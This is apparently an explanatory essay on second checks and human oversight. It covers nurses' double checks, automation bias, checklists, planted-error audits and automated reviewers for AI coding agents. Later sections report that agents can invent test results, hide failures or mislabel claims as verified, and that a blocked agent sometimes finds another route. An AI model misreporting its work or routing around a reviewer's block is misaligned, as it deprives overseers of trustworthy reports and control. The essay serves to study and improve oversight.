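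Splitting the nurses by experience changes the picture.

| Clinical experience | Single nurses found | Two independent checks would find | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 89% | 77.7% |
| Under five years | 73.0% | 93% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86% | 82.5% |

Pairs of experienced nurses did nearly as well as two independent checkers would, although experienced nurses caught fewer errors alone than newer nurses did. Newer nurses did no better in pairs than alone, and their six-point drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, shared blind spots can't explain it, because an error that neither nurse can see would be missed by one nurse as well as by a pair. Newer nurses also detected errors at a 26% higher rate when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair, which looks like loafing.

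The second check added about five minutes to each set of drugs, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. It raised detection by 11.4 percentage points, so it pays only if p × L, the chance of a dangerous error times the cost of the harm, is more than about $44. If one set in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, the harm would have to cost at least $44,000. An overdose of a heart drug could easily cause that much harm, unlike a late vitamin tablet.

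Double checking is harder on wards than in simulations. In an earlier study, Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained each step. The nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of those, or 1%. For 92.5%, a second nurse took part, but the first gave away some of the answer, such as the name of the drug. For the rest, the second check was incomplete or missing.

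Doses with a mandatory double check had 72 errors per 100, and doses that should have had one but didn't had 71, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. A nurse who has just heard "ten milligrams" is likely to see ten milligrams, so the second signature adds little. Workload is the better-supported explanation for why nurses don't check independently, though talking a dose through may also feel friendlier than silently redoing a colleague's sum. Nurses in the later trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. Even checking together took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital.

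Double checks did seem to help when nurses chose to make them. Among 1,577 doses for which policy left the decision to the nurse, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 per 100 without one. Perhaps nurses know which doses most need a second check, as the economic view would suggest. But they were also more likely to ask for one when they weren't doing other tasks at the same time, and that alone may have prevented errors.

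One American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Westbrook reports that a study of the change, covering 40 months and 4,417 children, found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths. This suggests that the old checks had been catching little. The error count is the weakest evidence, because a unit that drops second checks also loses one way of finding errors. Deaths are noticed with or without second checks, but they have so many causes that a small change would be hard to detect.

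### Checking after a robot or a stranger

A person who reviews a machine's work is also a second checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, analysed the work of 42 students who looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had prepared the marks. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, which let the computer record where people looked and for how long.

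The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result. Like some of Manzey's students, those working after the robot looked at defects without noticing them, and a manager who inspected the log would have found nothing wrong.

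Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students made less mental effort because the robot shared the task, but there may be a simpler explanation. The students who followed the robot had gone through 240 boards on which every defect was already marked in red, so they had never come across an unmarked one. This is an extreme form of the low-prevalence effect, which doesn't require a teammate. They had also had less practice at spotting defects unaided. Nobody in the experiment followed a human inspector, so it can't show whether having the robot as a teammate made any difference.

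The second check still helped. The robot alone missed 5 of 96 defects, while the robot and a student together missed 1.7. A student as attentive as those who worked alone would have cut this to 0.8.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether hiding the first checker's marks from the second improves checking. People searched pictures that imitated breast X-rays for a rare letter E among similar Fs. In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair, and neither inspector saw the other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Two of them would together find about 64% if their misses were independent, and the pairs found 71%. The first and second inspectors spent as long on each picture as people working alone and searched as much of it, so there was no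 sign of loafing.

These pairs came closer to independence than the nurses did, perhaps because they never met, whereas two nurses at a bedside can hear each other and see each other hesitate. The pairs' computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. The marks were right for 240 pictures and then stopped, which left nine unmarked targets in the last 80. Second inspectors spent less time on each picture than first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but they found about as many of the nine targets as people working alone (3.1 compared with 3.2). They also averaged fewer false alarms (0.4 compared with 1.6). They seem to have wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark to a picture that a reliable partner had passed.

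Seeing the partner's marks therefore did no measurable harm, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 19. But in earlier experiments that Cymek describes, set in a simulated chemical plant, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and missed more, while those who didn't see the ratings kept checking as usual. The main difference is that people in the chemical plant had three tasks to do at once. As in the 1993 flight simulation, people neglected the check when other work competed for their attention. This fits the attention and workload views better than the idea that people slacken whenever they share a job.

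A second person who watches at the same time may add nothing. Skitka had 144 students fly the same kind of simulated flights as before, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, with an automated aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. The co-pilots had less attention to give because they also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Because only the pilot could press the buttons, a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot.

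### Answering before the machine does

If checkers give in to an answer they have already seen, a designer can make them think first. This approach, called cognitive forcing, came from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name a second possible illness before settling on the first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice, with designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often than when they got the advice with an explanation. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people found the most effective designs frustrating. That gives software companies a reason not to use them.

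Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three designs meant to force deliberation failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the group designers would most want to make deliberate.

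In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a trial of forced answers with an AI that gradually broke down. They recruited 48 people whom they call physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in testing as 96%. During the trial, it correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

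Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own answer and rated their confidence, then could revise the answer after seeing the verdict. In the last block, 52% of final answers were right among those who answered first, compared with 65% among those who saw the AI first. This gap between two groups of 24 could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

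The participants who answered first hadn't lost their skill, since their answers before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. But they then gave up some of their right answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to its verdict replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Deference explains this, not inattention, because they had listened to the recording and reached a view. Deferring was reasonable given what they had been told. By the formula for a junior who disagrees with a senior, when a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the doctor is right in only 14% of cases. Deferring is then the best policy, provided that the 96% figure is true.

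The disagreements were evidence that the AI had become less reliable. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with it on about 26% of recordings in the first block and 80% in the last. Yet only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants became less confident in their own first answers during the session, although those answers were no worse. They seem to have taken the disagreements as a sign that their own judgment was getting worse, much as a trainee does when disagreeing with a consultant.

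Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice such a breakdown, because they can track an AI's output over many cases. A hospital that recorded doctors' first answers could see disagreements with the AI rise from a quarter of cases to most of them, so the answers would be useful even if giving them didn't help the doctors. However, real malfunctions are usually subtler than a drop from 90% to zero, and tiredness may have played some part in the results because the experiment always presented the blocks in the same order.

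### Making people responsible

In the inequality from the first section, accountability increases the part of L that falls on the overseer. Whether this improves checking depends on what the overseer is accountable for. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job did not have this benefit. This makes sense if people put their effort into what they expect to be asked about. For example, a claims reviewer whose scorecard counts cases per hour is accountable for speed.

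Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's reminder may have added little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they flew and how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

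Accountability had a clearer effect in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students used an automated aid to pick out enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this gap disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. The result may not carry over to overseers whose system fails once in 1,000 cases, because they have far fewer reasons to distrust it than people whose aid is wrong 40% of the time.

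In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026, Liu and Wu varied how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers. Ninety-six licensed Chinese physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2 and could change their own if the two differed. The researchers told one group that the physician bore full responsibility and another that physicians and developers shared it equally. They reminded a third group of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, and told the fourth nothing about responsibility.

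Physicians told they had full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, and those told nothing about responsibility were right in 59.2%. The results were most likely similar because doctors assume they are responsible unless told otherwise. When responsibility was shared equally, accuracy was 49.6%. That drop could be due to chance, but physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely. Reminders at moments of disagreement raised accuracy to 71.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every ten cases.

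The first diagnoses were about equally good in all four groups, so the differences arose when physicians decided whether to change their minds. Physicians who shared responsibility and physicians who got reminders both revised their diagnoses more often than the group with no statement. On balance, the revisions seem to have made diagnoses worse in the shared-responsibility group and better in the reminder group. The reminders may therefore have helped physicians judge which advice to take, rather than just making them more or less likely to take it. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the study needs repeating. Reminders also can't help when a physician and the AI make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree.

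Timing may explain why these reminders worked when a similar idea had failed decades earlier. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the automated aid, and it made no difference to their errors. Readers learn nothing about a particular case from a prompt that appears every time, whereas a disagreement occurs only sometimes and gives them a reason for suspicion. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could still erode the effect in daily use, and ten cases are too few to show whether it would.

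Financial incentives have been no more reliable than blame. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a bonus for correct results made people rely less on wrong answers. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports a much larger experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions, found that financial incentives had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance best, and sceptics caught more errors. A bonus can make reviewers try harder, but it doesn't show them where to look, whereas sceptics already expect to find errors.

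The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, notes that people in that experiment were also less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If rejecting a suggestion takes thirty seconds and accepting it takes one, every error a reviewer finds makes more work for him, so he has a small reason not to find any. This supports the economic view, but the designer decides how much work a correction takes. Removing the extra work would probably cost a company less than a bonus large enough to outweigh it.

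None of these experiments put anyone's job or licence at stake. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered trial that runs until December 2027, is testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects people's reliance on its forecasts.

### Telling people how the machine fails

Training costs less than a second checker, and Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, which were always right, while others learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes, and how to avoid each.

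Telling students that they must verify made no significant difference. They followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. Students who had been taught about automation bias followed 2.59, which is a third fewer than 3.84 but still more than two in five. The lesson had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

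The attention view can explain why training reduced one kind of error and not the other. A wrong instruction appears on the screen, so it can remind a person of the training when it applies. When the aid misses an event, the person has to remember to look without any cue. Training might therefore help a developer catch a dangerous command that an agent proposes, but probably not a test that the agent didn't run.

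In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues had participants choose job applicants using a dashboard on which an AI ranked them. One group got general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to verify more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. People who verified more also chose more suitable applicants, so at least some of the extra checks could reveal a mistake.

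A person reminded that she is responsible learns that an error would be her fault, but not that one is likely or where it might be. The reminder raises L, while the warning raises her estimate of p. If she thinks the system is almost never wrong, even a fourfold increase in L may not justify the check. Skitka's results give some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, provided that the training explains how the errors happen. In Skitka's earlier experiment, merely telling students that the aid was fallible had not been enough.

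## How to design checks that accuse no one

A nurse who has learned how doses go wrong still has to decide whose dose to question, and that decision is what gives offence. Suppose she distrusts some of her colleagues and checks their doses more often than other people's. A colleague she checks can then estimate the chance that she distrusts him:

(u × a) / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

where u is the share of colleagues she distrusts, a the chance that she checks a dose from one of them, and b the chance that she checks a dose from anyone else. If she distrusts one colleague in ten, and checks 80% of that colleague's doses and 10% of everyone else's, the answer is 47%. If she checks everybody equally often, a and b are the same and the answer is 10%, which is what he could have assumed before she asked. A check carries no insult when the checker did not choose it, because it then reveals nothing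 about whom the checker trusts.

However, the person being checked must be able to see that the checker had no choice. Telling clients that professional standards required an auditor's questions did not significantly reduce their resentment, perhaps because the standards let the auditor decide how hard to press. Third-party disclosure worked better in the dice experiment, especially when the adviser didn't know about it and so couldn't infer anything from a refusal.

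### Checks on everybody and checks by lot

A receptionist who asks everyone for a badge, including the chief executive, insults nobody. If she starts letting people she recognizes in without one, anyone she does ask can tell that she takes him for a stranger, and a confident intruder can count on her being too embarrassed to ask.

A call-back rule gives the accounts clerk the same protection. The clerk phones a number already on file before releasing any payment above a set amount, whoever requested it. If one request in 1,000 is fake and a $2 call exposes 95% of the fakes, as in the earlier figures, a call is worth making for any payment above about $2,100. If the clerk would also pay $20 to avoid the awkwardness of asking, the break-even payment rises to about $23,000. A rule that removed all the awkwardness would therefore make calls worthwhile for payments about a tenth as large.

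Exceptions undo this. If directors can waive the call, the clerk has to decide whether to insist, and a fraudster posing as a director will ask for the waiver. The message to Arup's employee described a secret transaction, and secrecy is a convenient reason to skip a procedure. The 15 transfers averaged more than HK$13 million, so almost any threshold for requiring a call would have covered them. A fraudster who knew the threshold could request many smaller payments instead, unless the rule counted the total going to each new account.

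Checking everything often takes too much work, so a reviewer can check a random sample instead. A program, or someone in another department, picks 5% of the week's work for the reviewer to check. The draw can select some kinds of work more often than others, for example by including every deletion on a shared server but only one file listing in 100, as long as it ignores who did the work. If only one person on the team makes deletions, a rule about deletions singles her out. A fixed draw also gives the employer the commitment missing from the inspection game, because nobody can call off the check.

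People may not believe that the draw is random. If one person's work is drawn each week in a team of ten, someone will be picked two weeks running about five times a year, and may well wonder why. Publishing the method and letting staff watch the draw should help. It is more serious if a reviewer quietly swaps an awkward file for an easier one, because the reviewer is then choosing whose work to check. The experiments on auditors and advisers didn't compare chosen checks with random ones, so the claim that a draw prevents offence rests more on reasoning than on trials.

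### Words for the junior to say

A junior who finds a fault this way still has to tell the senior about it. Airlines began to train crews for this after the crash of Flight 173. NASA held a workshop in 1979, United launched the first comprehensive programme in 1981, and by the 1990s this training, known as crew resource management, was standard around the world. Captains remain in command but learn to draw on their crews, who are trained to question them.

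Part of the method is to settle the wording in advance. In a challenge-and-response checklist, one pilot reads out an item and the other looks at the instrument and answers. A first officer who reads "fuel?" from a list isn't doubting the captain, since the same question comes up on every flight. An item requiring the minutes of fuel remaining would have prompted the calculation that nobody on Flight 173 did aloud. But a pilot can answer from habit without looking. It is harder to say "4,000 pounds" automatically than "checked", although the operators Bainbridge described wrote down numbers without noticing them.

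The two-challenge rule applies when a senior ignores a warning. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a simulation exercise for trainee anaesthetists, describes the version in TeamSTEPPS, an American training programme for hospital staff. The speaker firmly and respectfully states the concern, the problem and a solution. If the senior ignores this, the speaker raises it again and makes sure the senior acknowledges hearing it. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the speaker can use stronger set phrases ("I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "This is a safety issue") or call a supervisor.

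Because the rule requires trainees to repeat a warning, the repetition reveals little about a trainee's opinion of the consultant. A consultant who knows the script can also recognise the warning, whereas the obstetricians in Ontario mistook hints for ordinary remarks. If a senior takes in half of all warnings, at least one of two will get through 75% of the time, but only if the misses are independent. A captain preoccupied with the landing gear might miss both, which is why the rule requires an acknowledgement.

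The trainee still chooses whether to make the first challenge, so the script lowers the social cost without removing it. It also does little for a trainee who defers to the consultant's expertise and so has no concern to raise.

The evidence for the rule comes mostly from simulations. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of cancer staff, cites research in which trainee anaesthetists who had learned the rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. The cancer staff worried about damaging a colleague's standing with the patient even more than about damaging their own relationship with the colleague, which makes "This is a safety issue" hard to say in front of a patient. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, a mentor in Bihar, India, described nurses using the rule to tell doctors that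 a proposed drug would not prevent a patient's convulsions. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account. Practice in speaking up doesn't guarantee a challenge, as the students who watched the mannequin's oxygen fall showed.

In August 2011, a First Air jet crashed at Resolute, in northern Canada, after a compass fault gave the crew a wrong heading. The first officer tried several times to tell the captain that something was wrong, but the captain dismissed the warnings. Canadian investigators attributed this partly to the lack of a standard way to communicate such warnings.

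### Checklists with the power to stop

A checklist can give junior staff the authority to correct a senior colleague, as well as the words to do it. When a doctor puts a tube into one of a patient's large veins, some hospitals have a lower-ranking observer tick off the steps that prevent infection and speak up if the doctor misses one. If the observer can also stop the procedure, the burden of justification shifts from the observer to the doctor, who has to explain why it should continue.

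The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team pauses to go through part of it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. WHO guidance allows the person running the list, often a nurse, to keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each step, but warns that this may irritate colleagues.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared patients' outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist. Of 3,733 patients who had operations before the change, 1.5% died, compared with 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards. Complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists, with more than 100,000 operations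 in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance.

The Ontario figures rule out anything close to the earlier halving of deaths, but they are compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of dying, which would still be useful. If the checklist caused the whole drop from 0.71% to 0.65%, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. Neither study compared its hospitals with others that had no checklist, so other changes at the eight hospitals could explain part of the earlier improvement. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 review, found agreement among the meta-analyses that the checklist reduces deaths and complications, but it rated overall confidence in them as critically low. None of these results isolates the effect of giving a junior the power to stop.

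David Urbach, who led the Ontario study, suspected that the hospitals had not really accepted a checklist imposed on them. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, he contrasted them with hospitals that develop their own checklist and are motivated to use it. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard questioned whether the hospitals had used the checklist as faithfully as they reported.

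Video from a Danish operating room supports Leape's doubt. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. The records showed that staff completed 89% of the 28 items on the hospital's version of the checklist, but the video showed 47%. The pause before the first cut covered eight items and typically lasted 42 seconds. Staff skipped the final pause in nine operations, but the records showed it missing in only about three.

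Staff may have checked more than the video shows, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. If a nurse read the patient's wristband silently, it didn't count. But the pauses are meant to let everyone hear the answer and object. Nurses started about half of the pauses before the first cut, yet surgeons led the talking in all but two, so the checklist did little to put a junior in charge.

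### What keeps a universal check real

These recordings are good evidence for the objection that a check required of everyone turns into a ritual. The Sydney hospital where nurses almost never made the independent checks that its policy required is further evidence. A required check offends nobody because nobody chose to make it, but for the same reason the checker may have no particular suspicion to guide her attention.

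Reporting rules can make this worse. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, based on observing 51 operations at a Canadian teaching hospital, found that the hospital's reports relied on a compliance form rather than the checklist itself, so a nurse could satisfy the hospital by completing the form. In *Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2023 audit, staff completed the part that resembles paperwork more reliably than the parts that require the team to talk.

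Senior staff also affect whether a check is actually carried out. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a study of 212 blood-vessel procedures in Belgium in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. A nurse who insists on it with such a surgeon is again making a personal choice, and an awkward one. Turley and Brindle recommend adapting the list to the team's work, getting senior surgeons to lead by example, and using continuous video to show teams what they actually do.

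Each question on a checklist should require people to look before they answer, so "Which side?" is better than "Side confirmed?" The list should be short enough to finish in the time available, and someone other than the people who fill it in should compare it with what happened. Even then, video shows only whether the team carried out the steps, not whether they would have noticed a mistake. The most direct way to find that out is to plant a mistake.

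### Planted errors at the airport

Airports plant fake threats on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat is then told it was fake. Screeners could go a whole career without finding a real bomb, so the fake ones give them something to find and show how often they find it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many European airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

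Planting errors for checkers to find removes much of the social cost of reporting, because reporting a planted error accuses no one. If most of the errors checkers find are planted, they can also report a real one without first deciding whether a colleague has made a mistake.

Planting errors may also make people more vigilant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners said the projected images made the work more engaging. In one of the paper's own experiments, students searched for two rare letters, T and O. The researchers then added displays that always contained a target, usually the same letter. Students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the other rose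 only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

In a version where the extra displays always contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter, which may explain why. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes similar results from an earlier baggage experiment, in which frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns. A team that plants only arithmetic mistakes may therefore get better at catching them without getting better at catching a forged invoice.

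The planted displays made up a quarter of all the displays in the letter experiment, which would take a lot of work to match in an office. A handful of seeded errors a week can measure vigilance, but may be too few to raise it. Planted errors can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two ways of searching imitation breast X-rays that took the same amount of work. Either two people searched each image, or one person did and the time saved went on extra images with planted tumours, which the researchers had openly announced. With more realistic tumours, the planted images raised both detections and false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people got better at telling tumours from harmless spots. They had become more willing to say "tumour", which is worthwhile only if a miss does enough more harm than a false alarm.

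### When checkers recognise the plants

A seeded error measures nothing useful if people can tell it was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from their own airport, each with a threat projected into it. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others put a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on a small purse. Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

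Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, since (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 is 0.82. The real figure could be higher, because not every unrealistic image is easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats but are still useful for comparing screeners. Outsiders can't easily check this. GAO, the US government's audit office, withheld American screeners' scores from a report because the data were sensitive or possibly unreliable.

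*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in AI agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the data to judge performance, and that a measure loses value once people aim for it. A reviewer who fears for her job has a strong reason to learn what the planted errors look like and search for those instead of real dangers. The employer should tell staff that it plants errors, vary the errors, and use the results mainly to judge how well the checking is set up.

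Anthropic's planted command showed that a single planted error can reveal a lot, but it must be harmless even if everyone misses it. For example, a team that plants an incorrect denial among real insurance claims needs to make sure that no patient receives it.

### Auditing 4,000 decisions a week

Suppose a team uses an AI system to decide 4,000 refund claims a week, and a program draws 200 of them at random for people to audit. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain two errors on average. The chance that it contains none is

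0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

so about one week in eight, even perfect auditors would find nothing wrong. If the auditors catch only 70% of the errors they see, the chance of a clean report rises to 25%. They would have to audit about 430 decisions a week to bring it down to 5%.

The team doesn't know how good its auditors are, so it adds 20 seeded errors to the sample. The auditors catch 14, which is 70%. Twenty is a small number, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of catch rates that fit the result:

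(c + z² / 2n ± z × √(c × (1 − c) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

where c is the share caught, n the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range runs from about 48% to 85%. The auditors may be missing anything from one error in seven to half of them. If they keep catching 70% for four weeks, the total is 56 out of 80 and the range narrows to between 59% and 79%.

Now suppose that the auditors also report three real errors. If they missed none, 1.5% of decisions are wrong, or 60 a week. If they catch only 70% of errors, the estimate rises to 86 (60 divided by 0.7). The catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which puts the estimate between 70 and 125. Even that range is too narrow, because the sample could easily have contained one error or six by chance.

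The seeded errors are most useful when the auditors report no real errors. At a 1% error rate and a 70% catch rate, the chance of ten clean weeks in a row is less than one in a million, so either the system has improved or the auditors have stopped looking. If the auditors still catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the system has probably improved, but if they now catch only four, the clean reports are little evidence that it has.

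This assumes planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. If seven of the 20 planted errors were obvious and the auditors caught all of them, their other seven catches came from the 13 harder ones, a rate of only 54%. The team can make the planted errors more realistic by copying errors that customers or later reviews have exposed, though this leaves out the kinds nobody has found yet.

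The audit also removes most of the insult. Because the program chooses which decisions to audit, being audited implies nothing about the work of the developer, the manager or the clerk who entered the claim. With 20 seeded errors and about two real ones, about ten in every eleven errors that auditors find will be planted. At three minutes per decision, the audit takes 11 hours a week. The auditors need that time protected, and Mitchell and colleagues add that auditors should not benefit when the AI's output is approved.

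### Systems that invite checking

Designers can also make an AI system's work faster to check. A link to the exact passage might cut the time a reviewer needs to find a figure's source from two minutes to ten seconds, which lowers t in the basic inequality. Labeling the claims that the system did not verify can raise the reviewer's estimate of p for those claims. A message such as "please correct me if this is wrong" is meant to lower s, but it may not help much, since most of the awkwardness seems to come from the people around the machine.

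Labelling unverified claims could help a great deal if the labels are accurate. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, four of which are wrong, and the reader has time to check 20. If she chooses at random, she will check an average of 0.8 wrong claims. If the system labels 20 claims as unverified and three of the wrong ones are among them, she can check all three. But she is less likely to find the fourth, because she has a reason not to check the unlabelled claims.

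The system under review writes the labels, though, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can misreport what they did or hide a failure. An agent that invents a test result can also label it as verified. Evidence is more useful when it comes from a source the agent can't rewrite, such as a log kept by separate software or the original document. It also has to answer the reader's question, because a link to a 90-page report can make a claim look well supported without making it much easier to check.

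Inviting people to check may increase their trust more than their checking. Product messages already tell people to double-check AI output, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the tools for doing so are mostly missing. They also note that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and the earlier experiments with citations and a warm tone suggest the same danger. The plain warning in the hiring experiment did increase checking, but it described a weakness in the system, whereas "feel free to check my work" mainly suggests confidence.

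Inviting readers to check a system's answers can increase both the number who check and the number who accept a wrong answer. In an invented example, 30% of readers check a wrong answer, a check exposes the error 80% of the time, and 60% of those who don't check accept the answer, so 48% of all readers accept it. Adding an invitation raises the share who check to 35%, but it also makes the system seem more honest, so 75% of the others accept the answer and the total rises to 56%. A company that counted only clicks on its sources would call this an improvement. It could learn which version lets more errors through by showing readers the same seeded errors with and without the invitation.

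## Should routine approvals be handed to an automated reviewer?

All these designs keep a person doing the checking, but some AI companies have given the routine part to a program. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, a similar program, the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

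Both programs let low-risk actions through without review. In Claude Code, an agent can read files and edit the project it is working on. For most other actions, a language model compares the proposed command with what the user asked for and with rules against things like destroying data or switching off security. If it blocks the command, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

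*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. Under manual approval, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three.

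### What a machine reviewer does better

A program doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. A program also has no career to protect, and *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that language models resist pressure from investors better than people do. Because the program reviews everyone's commands, the developer who would pay $2 to avoid seeming to doubt the team leader's script doesn't have to single that script out for checking.

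Persuasive text can still mislead an automated reviewer, though. Anthropic found that its classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, so Anthropic now gives it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Nobody can filter what a nurse hears in this way, so a nurse checking a dose also hears the consultant's impatience.

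Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that were approved manually with ones that went through automated review. All of them came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automated review.

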